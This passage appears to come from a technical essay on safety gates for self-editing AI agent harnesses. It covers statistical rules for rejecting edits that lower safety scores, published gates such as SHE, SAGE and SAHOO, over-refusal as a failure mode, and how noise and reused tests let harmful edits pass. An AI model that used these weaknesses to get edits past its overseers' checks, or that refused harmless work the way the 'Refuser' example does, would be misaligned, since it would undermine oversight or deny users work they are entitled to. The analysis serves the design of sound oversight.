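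This limit applies to the number of failures, regardless of which tasks fail. If the current library fails two previously passed tasks, a candidate can fix those two, break two others, and stay within the limit. One of the newly broken tasks might require the agent to avoid ordering the same drug twice. GRASP has no separate test for such mistakes, because all its counts measure whether the agent completed a task correctly.

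The cap seems to help protect task quality. On one clinical benchmark, the full system scored 88.8% and a version without the cap scored 81.8%. The full system's scores had a standard deviation of 5.8 points between runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

*HarnessX* (2026) describes a gate that rejects an edit if it loses even one previously solved task. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in two attempts, so the gate doesn't count a drop from two successes to one as a loss.

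### A large gain beside a small loss

Lopsided handles 15 more deletion cases safely but refuses one fewer harmful request. Many people would accept that trade, but the no-loss criterion rejects it. A gate that tolerates up to two lost refusals accepts it because the loss is small, regardless of the size of the gain. If Lopsided had lost three refusals, that gate would have rejected it even if it never deleted a file without asking.

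Trades of this shape do turn up in practice. Qu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SHE*, built a system that edits only the safety parts of a harness, which are its system prompt, its rules, its memory of past failures and its policy on tools. If $S$ is the safety score and $U$ the score for useful work, a candidate replaces the best harness so far when

$$S(c) > S(b) \quad \text{and} \quad U(c) \ge U(b).$$

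SHE gates on both safety and usefulness but reverses their usual roles, since it aims to improve safety and requires that usefulness not fall. It also uses a single safety score for all its tasks, although they come in six versions, one without an attack and five with different kinds of attack.

After the run, Qu and colleagues put the starting system prompt back into the finished harness to see what the evolved prompt had contributed. The evolved prompt lowered the success rate of attacks that hide malicious instructions in outside material from 9.8% to 6.0%, and of attacks that combine several methods from 4.8% to 1.1%. The success rate of attacks that poison the agent's context rose from 5.0% to 6.0%. The average fell from 7.0% to 5.5%, so the evolved prompt is better on safety under SHE's rule. A no-loss veto with one test per attack type would reject it for the rise in context poisoning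 if the scores were taken at face value. That rise amounts to about two of 185 tasks and could easily be chance.

Splitting an edit is often better than accepting or rejecting all of it. If one part improves deletions and a separate part weakens refusals, the agent can submit only the first part. This works best when edits are small, which is one reason Self-Harness (Zhang et al.) requires each self-edit to address a single kind of failure. It doesn't work when the same sentence in a prompt causes both effects.

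### An incumbent that is already below the floor

Suppose the floor for deletions is 75 and the current agent scores 60. The floor rejects a candidate that scores 70 and solves more tasks, even though it is better in every respect, so the operator is left with the agent that scores 60. A floor makes sense as a condition for putting an agent into use, but as a rule for choosing between two versions, it can leave the worse one in place.

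One repair is to hold the candidate to the floor or to the incumbent's score, whichever is lower:

$$s_k(c) \ge \min\big(f_k, s_k(b)\big).$$

The candidate that scores 70 now passes. Once a later version exceeds 75, the ordinary floor applies again. But this rule also lets an agent stay at 60 indefinitely while it gets better at its tasks, so an operator who wants the problem fixed should require a gain on every test where the incumbent is below the floor. Yang's proposal makes no exception for an incumbent below $\tau_s$, so it rejects every edit that doesn't clear the floor in one step.

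Criteria that compare the candidate with the incumbent have the opposite weakness, because they assume the incumbent's behaviour is good enough. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *SAHOO* that their own method has this weakness. It measures how far a model has drifted from its starting point, so if the starting model was already misaligned, it measures drift from misalignment. Using a floor and a no-loss criterion together addresses both weaknesses, but it also rejects useful changes that only partly repair a fault.

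### Agents that refuse too much

A gate based only on refusals and deletions would accept Refuser. The four veto criteria reject it only because each includes a condition on quality. That condition is easy to leave out of the tolerance-plus-gain criterion. If somebody applies the tolerances only to the safety tests, a gain in refusals satisfies the rest of the rule and Refuser passes.

*SHE* addresses this by requiring that the agent's useful work does not fall, and before any testing it discards edits that remove capabilities unnecessarily or restrict the agent without evidence. The search in *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) builds only on harnesses with adequate task completion, so that an apparent gain in safety cannot come from giving up on the work. *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combines an average with a veto. A candidate must raise the average reward on a mixed set of harmless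 and adversarial tasks by at least $\delta$, and a separate check rejects it if it gets worse in safety, in useful work on harmless tasks, or in the quality of execution (for example, invalid tool calls).

A condition on average quality blocks an edit that makes the agent refuse everything, but not one that makes it refuse every medical question while improving its coding enough to keep the average up. Needless refusal should therefore have its own test, made up of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

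Improving the score on this second test can lower the score on the first. For example, an agent might estimate how harmful each request is and refuse when the estimate exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. Raising it does the reverse. If the gate allows no loss on either test, it blocks any edit that moves the threshold far enough in either direction to change the scores. To change the scores and still pass, an edit must make the agent better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

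Qu and colleagues tested several harnesses on harmless tasks and on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. Without any defence, the agent refused 33.5% of the harmful tasks and scored 75.6% on the harmless ones. SafeHarness, an existing set of safety checks, raised refusals to 74.4% but lowered the harmless score to 68.2%. SHE's starting harness raised refusals to 78.4% and the harmless score to 77.9%. A gate that rejects any drop on either test would reject SafeHarness and accept SHE's starting harness, and both decisions look right.

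The no-loss rule works less well if the incumbent's refusal threshold is poorly set. Suppose an agent refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests but also turns away 30 of 100 harmless ones, and a candidate refuses 88 and turns away only ten. The no-loss rule keeps the incumbent. Floors of 85 harmful requests refused and 70 harmless requests answered would accept the candidate and let later versions vary within those limits. For a pair of opposed tests, floors are probably the better choice if somebody is willing to set an acceptable level for each.

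It isn't always clear which of the two tests a case belongs to. In one task from the benchmark that Qu and colleagues used for editing, the user says, "Download the best note-taking app on my phone." They count an attempt to install the app as unsafe. The evolved harness recommends apps and leaves the installation to the user, which they present as a success. The user might call it a needless refusal. The gate can only apply the label the test's designers chose.

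### How to divide a behaviour into tests

The number of tests matters as much as the criterion. Suppose the current agent refuses nine of ten harmful requests on each of ten topics. An edited version refuses all ten on five topics, nine on four others, and only seven on fraud. It passes if the 100 requests count as one test, because its score rises from 90 to 93, but it fails on fraud if each topic is a separate test.

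Splitting a test can only make the no-loss criterion stricter. If no topic gets worse, the total can't get worse either, but the total can rise while one topic falls. At one extreme, all safety cases form a single test and the veto protects only the safety average, as in SHE. At the other, every case is its own test. Each score is then either 0 or 1, so no loss means that no case that passed before the change may fail after it, and the veto is a cap of zero broken safety items.

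A gate's tolerance should account for the size and number of its tests. A tolerance of two percentage points allows two lost cases on a test of 100 cases but none on a test of ten, where one lost case is already ten points. If the tolerance is two cases per test instead, splitting one test into ten raises the total permitted loss from two cases to 20. A gate can prevent this by keeping the broad test alongside the narrow ones and blocking any change that exceeds the tolerance on any of them.

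Cases belong in the same test if a gain on one makes up for a loss on another. Two wordings of the same request for malware meet that condition, but a request for malware and a request for advice on self-harm don't, because different people get hurt. AgentHarm contains 440 harmful behaviours, derived from 110 base tasks in 11 categories of harm. Treating it as one test would let a gain on fraud offset a loss on harassment, while treating it as 440 tests would count four variants of the same task as separate behaviours. The 11 categories or the 110 base tasks are more sensible units.

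How to divide the safety cases into tests is a judgement about what matters, which can't be settled by statistics alone. There are statistical limits on how finely to divide them, because narrow tests have few cases and more tests mean more chances for an accidental failure. Whoever runs the gate should also fix the division before seeing any candidate's results. In the ten-topic example, someone who could choose between one test and ten after seeing the results could get either verdict.

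### What published gates protect

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, write the whole problem of harness improvement as a constrained one. The loop should maximise expected task success, subject to a limit on cost and to

$$\mathcal{G}_{\text{val}}(h, h_0) = 1,$$

where $h$ is the new harness, $h_0$ the founder's, and $\mathcal{G}_{\text{val}}$ a gate that returns 1 or 0. This is the form of a veto, since no amount of task success makes up for a 0. But their gate checks that the modified code runs and that the harness has not become worse on held-out validation tasks. Their comparison of more than a dozen current systems mostly lists checks of the same sort, on task success, token cost and generality.

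SAHOO comes closer, because it starts from a list of explicit constraints. In each cycle a language model revises its answer to a task, and the system checks whether the answer is valid code, for example, or whether it contains invented facts. With $K$ constraints $C_1, \dots, C_K$ and an answer $y$, the preservation score is

$$\text{CPS}(y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[C_k(y) \text{ holds}].$$

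Sahoo and colleagues call this a hard measure because an answer either meets a constraint or breaks it. But the score is an average, and the hard stop applies only when it reaches zero, so an answer that broke nine of ten constraints would score 0.1 and the loop could continue. On 63 questions about truthfulness, they counted 170 violations, 91 of them fabrications, with a mean score of 0.987. The system lists each violation in the next prompt with an instruction to fix it. It also halts if drift from the starting model grows too large, but the drift measure is also a weighted sum of changes in meaning, vocabulary, structure and the overall distribution of answers.

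| Gate | Condition on task quality | Condition on safety |
|---|---|---|
| GRASP (Moll and colleagues) | Net repairs, and no increase in failures on previously passed tasks | None |
| *HarnessX* | No solved task lost | None |
| Self-Harness (Zhang and colleagues) | No loss on either set of tasks, gain on at least one | None |
| SHE (Qu and colleagues) | No loss | One score must rise |
| SafeEvolve (Mao and colleagues) | No loss in useful work or execution | No loss in safety; the average of all rewards must rise |
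| Yang's proposal | Minimum gain | One floor, one limit on added risk, approved permissions only |
| SAHOO (Sahoo and colleagues) | Stops when gains level off or a relapse is likely | Stops when no constraint holds or drift is too large |

None of these rules gives each safety behaviour its own veto. Zhang and colleagues say that changes with higher stakes would need a stronger gate than theirs. SHE could add one without new test cases, because it already runs each of its 15 editing tasks under six conditions and could reject any change that lowers the score under any one condition. Each condition's score would then depend on 15 tasks, so one task that failed in both of its runs would lower that score by almost seven points.

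## Telling a real safety loss from chance in one decision

"Reject any edit that lowers a safety test" is not yet a complete rule. Because scores are noisy, somebody has to decide how strong the evidence must be and which way the decision goes when it is weak. There are three ways to do this:

- The raw-count rule rejects a candidate that fails more often than the incumbent on any safety test.
- The proof-of-harm rule rejects a candidate only if the results prove a loss on some test.
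- The proof-of-safety rule accepts a candidate only if the results prove, for every test, that any loss is smaller than the tolerance.

Here, a result "proves" a loss at the 5% level if an edit that caused no loss would produce a result that bad or worse at most 5% of the time. When the evidence is weak, the proof-of-harm rule therefore favors the candidate, and the proof-of-safety rule favors the incumbent. The raw-count rule doesn't account for the strength of the evidence.

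### Ten safety tests with 100 runs each

Suppose the incumbent and candidate versions of an agent each take ten independent safety tests, with 100 separate runs per test. The incumbent's true failure rate is 5% on every test. A harmless candidate has the same true rates, so any difference between the two versions' results is due to chance.

Under the raw-count rule, the candidate passes a test if it fails no more often than the incumbent. Each version fails about five times in 100, give or take two, and the chance that both fail equally often is 13.1%. Neither version is more likely to do worse, so the other 86.9% splits evenly and the candidate fails more often 43.5% of the time. It passes one test with probability 0.565 and all ten with probability

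$$0.565^{10} \approx 0.003.$$

The gate blocks the harmless edit about 99.7% of the time.

For the proof-of-harm rule, take a harmful candidate whose failure rate on one test has doubled from 5% to 10%. If the two versions really shared the average rate of 7.5%, the measured difference between them would have a standard error (its typical chance variation) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.075 \times 0.925}{100}} \approx 0.037,$$

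or 3.7 percentage points. Proof at the 5% level takes 1.645 standard errors, which is 6.1 points. The true difference is only five points, so the measured one exceeds 6.1 about 38% of the time. The test misses the doubling in the other 62%.

This rule also blocks about 40% of harmless edits ($1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$), because each of the ten tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. At the resulting 0.5% level, the gate blocks only 5% of harmless edits, but a difference must now reach 9.6 points to count as proof of a loss, and the test misses the doubling 89% of the time. With this correction, each added safety test makes a loss on the existing tests harder to detect.

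The proof-of-safety rule works with the largest loss that the results leave plausible. For a test with $n$ runs per version, the gate adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured rise in failures and accepts only if the total is below the tolerance $\varepsilon$. With true rates of 5% the standard error is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 / n} = \sqrt{0.095/n}$. A harmless candidate will sometimes look worse than it is, and to pass 99% of the time it needs room for another 2.326 standard errors of bad luck. The tolerance must therefore cover 3.97 standard errors, which gives

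$$n = \frac{3.97^2 \times 0.095}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

A tolerance of five points needs about 600 runs per version and test, and a tolerance of two points needs about 3,750. With ten tests and two versions, one decision takes about 12,000 runs at the five-point tolerance or 75,000 at the two-point tolerance. Even then, the harmless candidate passes all ten tests only about 90% of the time, since $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$.

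| Rule | Runs per version and test | Harmless edit blocked | Doubling missed on its test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 100 | 99.7% | 11% |
| Proof of harm, 5% level | 100 | 40% | 62% |
| Proof of harm, 0.5% level | 100 | 5% | 89% |
| Proof of safety, tolerance of 5 points | 100 | 99.9% | 5% |
| Proof of safety, tolerance of 5 points | 600 | 10% | 5% |

None of the rules works well with 100 runs. The proof-of-safety rule stays within its limit on accepting harmful edits at any sample size, but with small tests it does so by rejecting nearly every edit.

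The proof-of-harm rule is more lenient than the proof-of-safety rule when tests are small and stricter when they are large. Suppose the incumbent fails 5 of 100 runs. The proof-of-harm rule at the 5% level accepts a candidate with up to 11 failures, while the proof-of-safety rule with a tolerance of five percentage points accepts one with at most 4. If the incumbent fails 30 of 600 runs, the limits are 43 and 46. If it fails 500 of 10,000, they are about 550 and 940. In this last case, the proof-of-harm rule rejects a rise in the measured failure rate of little more than half a percentage point, while the proof-of-safety rule accepts a rise of up to 4.4 points because its tolerance permits a loss of that size.

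The tolerance cannot be zero under the proof-of-safety rule, because that would in effect require a candidate to improve on every safety test. A candidate exactly as safe as the incumbent would pass each test only 5% of the time, however many runs it got, and would almost never pass all ten.

### Small tests in practice

Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, applied the raw-count rule to harm. Their harness surrounds a chat model with keyword checks, safety guidance and a filter on its answers. In each round, another model proposes one change. The gate accepts the change if, on a set of development cases, measured harm does not rise, refusals of harmless requests rise by no more than two percentage points, and at least one of the two measures falls.

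One edit reduced total failures on both models tested, but the gate rejected it because harmful answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from four to five. It rejected another because the count rose from two to three. An earlier edit failed because a platform error deleted one of the candidate's results, leaving it with one unsafe answer in 89 against the incumbent's one in 90, which the gate treated as a rise. Khan and colleagues then changed the gate to compare only cases that both versions had completed. Some of these rejected edits may have been harmful, but a difference of one answer is too small to show whether they were.

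The same study contains a case that the proof-of-harm rule would get wrong if the loss is real. The researchers tested the harness that had evolved on Haiku with GPT-5.3-Codex. Compared with no harness, the share of attacks that led to unsafe behaviour rose from 8.0% to 13.3%. The harness made 10 safe items unsafe and four unsafe items safe, and a difference that large would arise by chance 18% of the time. A gate that requires proof of harm would therefore have accepted the harness. But Khan and colleagues point out that the rise appeared on every benchmark of harmful requests, and this result is not evidence that the harness was safe.

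Allowing small losses does not solve the problem if the gate applies the allowance to the measured score. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a component called Jev handles some of an agent's steps without calling a stronger model. The researchers decided in advance to tolerate a measured drop in task success of up to two points, and all three model families met that standard. For Kimi, however, the results were compatible with a true drop of five points, so a rule requiring proof that the true drop was no more than two points would have rejected it.

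Most agent experiments have too few runs to show that a safety loss is small. *Mind the GAP* (2026), which compares the safety of agents' text with the safety of their actions, had about 252 runs for each combination of model and instructions. The smallest difference it could detect with 80% power was 10 to 13 points. That estimate is optimistic because the calculation treated repeated runs of the same scenarios as independent.

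Repeated runs are a particular danger for a gate because rerunning an old test case is much easier than writing a new one. *Stateful CARS* (2026) reports 90 paired runs, but these came from only 15 tasks, each run in six variants. Four of the variants failed to meet a preset tolerance of 0.10 on the agent's reward only because the uncertainty was wider than the tolerance. Two variants of the same configuration showed a loss of 0.133 and a gain of 0.133. The researchers concluded that they would need 10 to 100 times as many tasks. In the ten-test calculation, the 600 runs must likewise be 600 different cases, unless the agent's behaviour hardly depends on the case.

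### Why proof of safety needs no correction for the number of tests

The proof-of-safety rule does not need the stricter per-test level that the proof-of-harm rule needed to control false alarms, because its false acceptances do not add up across tests. Statisticians call this result the intersection-union test.

In *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, Berger (1980) considers a buyer of upholstery fabric that must meet nine standards, such as those for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. The buyer wants the probability of accepting fabric that falls short on even one standard to be at most $\alpha$. Berger proposes testing each property separately at level $\alpha$ and accepting the fabric only if it passes every test.

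The proof is short. Suppose a candidate's loss on safety test $j$ is really as large as the tolerance or larger. The gate accepts the candidate only if it passes all $K$ tests, which includes passing test $j$. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{accept}) \le \Pr(\text{pass test } j) \le \alpha.$$

This bound does not depend on the number of tests. It also holds when the tests are not independent, which is useful because a single prompt change can affect refusals, privacy and file deletion together.

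The worst case for the gate is a candidate that only just violates one standard and easily meets the others. Its chance of acceptance is close to $\alpha$. A candidate that just violates two standards would pass two independent tests only 0.25% of the time at the 5% level. Even so, relaxing the level for each test when there are many would let a candidate that just violates one standard through more than 5% of the time.

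False rejections increase with the number of tests. If a harmless candidate has a 90% chance of passing each independent test, it passes ten of them 35% of the time. With a 99% chance per test, it passes ten 90% of the time and 50 only about 61%. Berger shows that, under certain conditions, no other rule with the same $\alpha$ rejects fewer good products, as long as a better measurement can never turn that rule's acceptance into a rejection. The remaining ways to reduce false rejections are more data, wider tolerances or fewer tests.

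This result depends on the word "every". *CIVeX* (2026) applies the same reasoning to individual actions of a language agent. Its checker has several models of how an action would affect the world, one of which is assumed to be right. If the checker allows the action only when the evidence is good enough under every model, each check can use the full level $\alpha$. If good evidence under any one of $K$ models were enough, each check would have to use $\alpha/K$.

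A veto gate that uses the tolerance-plus-gain criterion accepts an edit only if it shows no unacceptable loss on any test and a real gain on at least one. Only the gain condition needs a correction for multiple testing, because an edit that improves nothing has $K+1$ chances to look like an improvement, one on each safety test and one on quality. Specifying in advance that the gain must be in quality leaves one chance, so no correction is needed.

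A gate with a 5% level accepts at most 5% of harmful edits, but harmful edits can make up more than 5% of those it accepts. Suppose 900 of 1,000 proposed edits cause a loss equal to the tolerance and 100 are harmless. A gate that accepts 5% of the harmful edits and 90% of the harmless ones accepts 45 harmful and 90 harmless edits, so a third of the accepted edits are harmful. That share depends on how many of the proposed edits are harmful as well as on the gate. The 5% level also applies to a single decision, so a loop that makes hundreds of decisions needs an error budget for the whole run.

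### What zero failures prove

An agent often passes a safety test without a single failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an agent completes $n$ runs without a failure, its true failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A hundred clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. SHE had 15 tasks for each kind of attack, so a clean result would be compatible with a rate of up to 18%. Showing that an agent deletes the wrong file less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without an error, or about 4,700 if one of them fails.

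This bound suits a floor because a floor tests only the candidate, so luck in the incumbent's results doesn't affect it. Zero failures in 59 runs puts the bound on the failure rate below 5%. But requiring zero failures can easily reject a good candidate. One with a true failure rate of 1% will fail at least once in 59 runs about 45% of the time.

### Running both versions on the same cases

The sample sizes so far assume separate runs on separately chosen cases. In a paired comparison, the incumbent and the candidate are tested on the same cases. The gate counts only the cases where their results differ, because cases that both pass or both fail give no evidence about which version is better.

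McNemar's test turns these counts into a decision. Let $w$ be the number of cases that only the candidate passes and $\ell$ the number that only the incumbent passes. If the two versions are equally good, each of these $m = w + \ell$ cases is as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. Eight tosses give at least five heads 93 times in 256, or 36%, so five wins and three losses are little evidence that the candidate is better. Eight wins and no losses would occur by chance once in 256, which is good evidence that the candidate is better.

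How much pairing helps depends on where the failures come from. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a version fails case $i$, the same for both versions, and let $p$ be the average of these chances. The expected share of cases on which the two versions differ is

$$d = 2p(1-p) - 2\,\text{Var}(p_i),$$

where $\text{Var}(p_i)$ measures how much the chance of failure varies between cases. If the agent has a 5% chance of failing every case, the variance is zero, $d$ is 9.5%, and pairing saves nothing. If it nearly always fails the same few cases, the two versions seldom differ. With $d$ at 2%, the requirement for a two-point tolerance falls from about 3,750 cases to about 790.

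An even simpler paired test accepts an edit only if it breaks none of 149 safety cases. If an edit passes, we can be 95% confident that it breaks fewer than 2% of such cases in general, so its net loss is also below 2%. But random variation between runs will sometimes break a case even if the edit is harmless. If that happens in 1% of cases, a harmless edit passes only 22% of the time.

### SAGE: a paired gate that can abstain

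The gate that Wang and colleagues built, SAGE, extends McNemar's test by giving broken cases more weight. It scores an edit as

$$\Delta_\lambda = w - \lambda\ell,$$

where $\lambda \ge 1$ is the number of new successes needed to make up for one broken case. With $\lambda = 2$, an edit breaks even when two thirds of the cases that change are wins. In general, the break-even share is

$$q_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

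SAGE then computes $p_\lambda$, the probability that an edit that only breaks even would win at least as often as observed. This equals the probability of getting at least $w$ wins in $m$ tosses of a coin that lands on "win" with probability $q_\lambda$. For eight wins and no losses, $p_\lambda$ is $(2/3)^8$, or 3.9%, when $\lambda$ is 2. It rises to $(3/4)^8$, or 10%, when $\lambda$ is 3, so the same record no longer passes at the 5% level.

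The gate accepts an edit only if it meets three conditions:

$$\Delta_\lambda > 0, \qquad p_\lambda < \alpha, \qquad \frac{\ell}{n_S} \le \tau.$$

Here $n_S$ is the number of cases that the incumbent solves, so the last condition caps the share of those cases that an edit may break. Otherwise the gate abstains. If $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\tau$ are all 1, only the requirement of a positive net gain remains, and SAGE becomes the greedy gate.

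Wang and colleagues compared the regression rates of SAGE and SkillOpt's greedy gate on five benchmarks and four language models. The regression rate is the share of already solved items that an accepted edit breaks. Both conditions used the same optimizer, number of proposed edits and number of tokens. With DeepSeek-V4 on LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark, the rate was 36.5% under the greedy gate and 0% under SAGE. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about documents, it was 42.8% under the greedy gate and 0% under SAGE. SAGE had the lower rate in 19 of the 20 combinations of benchmark and model and tied in the other.

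A stricter gate could get a low regression rate just by accepting very few edits, so the final scores matter more. SAGE had a higher final score than the greedy gate in all 20 combinations, by 8.73 points on average. On LiveMath, DeepSeek-V4's score rose from 34.15 to 48.78. Most of the average gain came from looking at broken items. A version with the paired comparison but no significance test scored 6.20 points higher than the greedy gate, and the significance test added the other 2.53. The tables don't show the spread between repeated runs, but a gain in every combination is unlikely to be luck.

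These are all task items, and SAGE has no safety tests. Its rule would make a poor veto gate if applied unchanged to a safety test, because it requires evidence that an edit makes things better. An ordinary coding improvement should leave refusals unchanged, with no wins and no losses, so $p_\lambda$ is 1 and the gate abstains. A veto gate can use SAGE's test for the quality condition, but each safety test needs evidence that the loss is below a tolerance.

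### Separate data for choosing and for testing

All these calculations assume that the gate tests a candidate chosen without looking at the test results. Suppose a proposer writes 20 candidates, each with a true failure rate of 10% on a safety test, and the gate accepts any candidate with at most five failures in 100 cases. Each candidate has a 5.8% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 69%. If the gate then retests the candidate with the fewest failures on 100 new cases, that candidate's chance of passing the retest is again 5.8%.

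Seldonian algorithms, which take their name from a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, build this separation into machine learning. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed them for people who can recognise bad behaviour but are not experts in statistics. The user supplies one or more measures of bad behaviour $g_i$, where a value above zero is unacceptable, and a permitted probability of error $\delta_i$ for each. The designer then looks for an algorithm $a$ that solves

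$$\max_a f(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big(g_i(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta_i \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the solution that the algorithm returns, and $f$ measures how useful the algorithm is. The constraints apply to the algorithm because no algorithm can guarantee a good solution from every possible sample of data.

The common way to meet these constraints has three steps:

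1. Split the data into one part for choosing and another for testing.
2. Use only the first part to find the most promising candidate.
3. Use the second part to compute, for each $g_i$, an upper bound that holds with probability $1 - \delta_i$. Return the candidate if every bound is at or below zero, and otherwise return "no solution found".

For a veto gate with tolerances, $g_k$ is the candidate's loss on safety test $k$ minus the tolerance $\varepsilon_k$, and "no solution found" means keeping the incumbent. The second part of the data is not used to choose the candidate, so Berger's proof applies to whichever one is chosen, and no correction is needed for testing several constraints. Splitting the data leaves less in each part.

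Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two problems. In the first, several algorithms predicted the grades of 43,303 university students from their entrance exams. The standard algorithms predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. A Seldonian algorithm kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95%.

The second problem was to adjust insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes without increasing episodes of dangerously low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often increased them, even though its objective penalized them. The Seldonian version never increased them in 200 trials, and it found improvements with three to six months of data. In this case, testing for harm separately worked where including it in the average as a penalty did not.

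### Seldonian training of language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people prefer. The paper's version, HC-RLHF, uses people's comparisons of answers to learn a reward score for helpfulness and a cost score for harmfulness.

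Training maximises the reward while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the cost below a threshold $\tau$. The pessimism gives the model a better chance of passing the final test, which uses $m$ prompts held back from training. If $\bar{C}$ is the average cost of the model's answers to these prompts and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, the model passes when

$$\bar{C} + t\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}} \le \tau.$$

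The multiplier $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and grows as the permitted error $\delta$ shrinks. If the model fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found", and the developer can go back to the original model, which is safe only if that model was acceptable.

Chittepu and colleagues ran the whole procedure 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with $\delta$ set at 10%, and it never returned an unsafe model. With zero failures in 30 trials, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of unsafe results is below 9.5%, just under the promised 10%. But every candidate in these trials passed the safety test, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the test catches unsafe candidates.

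Safe RLHF, an earlier method, limits the estimated harmfulness of answers during training but has no final test. At the two strictest of five thresholds, it produced a model that exceeded the limit, while HC-RLHF met all five. There was only one run at each threshold. HC-RLHF's extra caution did not seem to make its answers less useful. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 new prompts and preferred HC-RLHF's for helpfulness in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 30%.

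The guarantee has three conditions that matter for a gate:

- It concerns the cost that a trained model assigns to each answer, so it doesn't cover harm that the cost model overlooks.
- It assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test.
- The t-distribution is only approximately right for samples that are not normally distributed.

Chittepu and colleagues suggest replacing the last of these with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded score. However, using it to show that a failure rate is below 5% takes about 600 runs without a failure, compared with 59 for the exact calculation for pass-or-fail results.

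HC-RLHF also has only one safety constraint, on the average cost over all prompts, so fewer insults could make up for more help with crime. The Seldonian method that HC-RLHF uses allows a separate constraint for each behaviour. A veto gate would need a cost and enough test prompts for each behaviour.

When a candidate fails its safety test, a gate may be able to apply the edit partially. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and a new policy that promises better results. It uses data from the safe policy to limit how much more likely any action can become than it was under that policy. The agent then behaves somewhere between the two policies. The method keeps the expected rate of violations below a level the user chooses, but this guarantee is an average over possible samples of data, so an unlucky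 sample can still give a worse result. The method also needs the probability that each policy gives to an action. Operators can get these probabilities for a model they run, but they are hard to calculate for a harness in which one action follows from many model calls and tool results.

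## Errors that accumulate when the same tests are used many times

Putting hundreds of candidates through a gate with the same test cases causes two separate problems.

One kind of error accumulates with the number of decisions. If a gate wrongly accepts a harmful candidate 5% of the time, about ten out of 200 harmful candidates will get through. If the decisions are independent, the chance that the gate stops all 200 is $0.95^{200}$, or about one in 28,000. Using new test cases for every decision would not change these numbers.

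The other error comes from reusing the tests. A version selected repeatedly on the same 50 cases does well on them partly because it is good and partly because it happens to suit them, so its score overstates how good it is. Requiring stronger evidence from each candidate doesn't fix this, because the evidence is biased.

### How selection inflates a score

Suppose an agent proposes four rewrites of its prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Even if all four are equally good, chance will spread out their scores, and the winner's score will probably be too high. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate by how much. Let $s$ be the typical spread in the candidates' true quality and $e$ the typical chance error specific to each candidate's score. Let $\kappa_K$ be the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which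 is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. On test items that no earlier decision used, the winner's measured gain over the incumbent is too high on average by

$$\kappa_K \, \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}.$$

If the true quality of four candidates typically varies by five points, a test with 16 items might have a chance error of 5.6 points and would then overstate the winner's gain by 4.3 points on average. With 256 items, the chance error is a quarter as large and the average overstatement is only 0.4 points. Trying 16 candidates instead of four on the 16-item test raises the average overstatement to 7.4 points.

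The bias grows further when most proposals are harmful and the gate accepts only those that appear to be improvements, because a harmful candidate needs luck to pass. A candidate that is truly worse than the incumbent by one standard error still scores higher than the incumbent about 16% of the time. When it does, its measured gain is about 1.5 standard errors too high on average.

Hu and Tang then ran real loops with reused test items. Small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds, with four candidates per round. The tasks were classifying questions (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). A greedy gate used the same 16, 64 or 256 items in every round, and 600 held-out items were used only to measure true accuracy. With 16 items, the final score on the gate's items was 13 to 20 points higher than held-out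 accuracy. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

Hiding the test cases from an agent does not make them safe to reuse. In these runs, the model that wrote the candidates never saw the gate's test cases, and its examples of failures came from a separate pool. The gate's test cases influenced the loop only by determining which candidates survived, and that was enough to inflate the scores.

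The same thing can make a loop appear to improve when it doesn't. In a later experiment, a newer model started from instructions that were already good. The table shows the average changes over eight runs, in percentage points.

| Task and gate | Gain on the gate's items | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| TREC, 16 items | +14.8 | −1.5 |
| TREC, 256 items | +6.0 | +4.6 |
| Banking77, 16 items | +11.7 | +0.2 |
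| Banking77, 256 items | +3.6 | +2.0 |

Selection can also make a safety record look better than it is. In one part of their study, So and colleagues checked accepted edits for new harm on 189 test runs and found none. If the runs were independent, the true rate would be below 1.6% with 95% confidence. But the runs used only 58 different tasks, and some of the edits were in the sample only because they had already shown no new harm at a veto gate. So and colleagues therefore do not treat the 1.6% as a guarantee.

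### Stricter gates over whole runs

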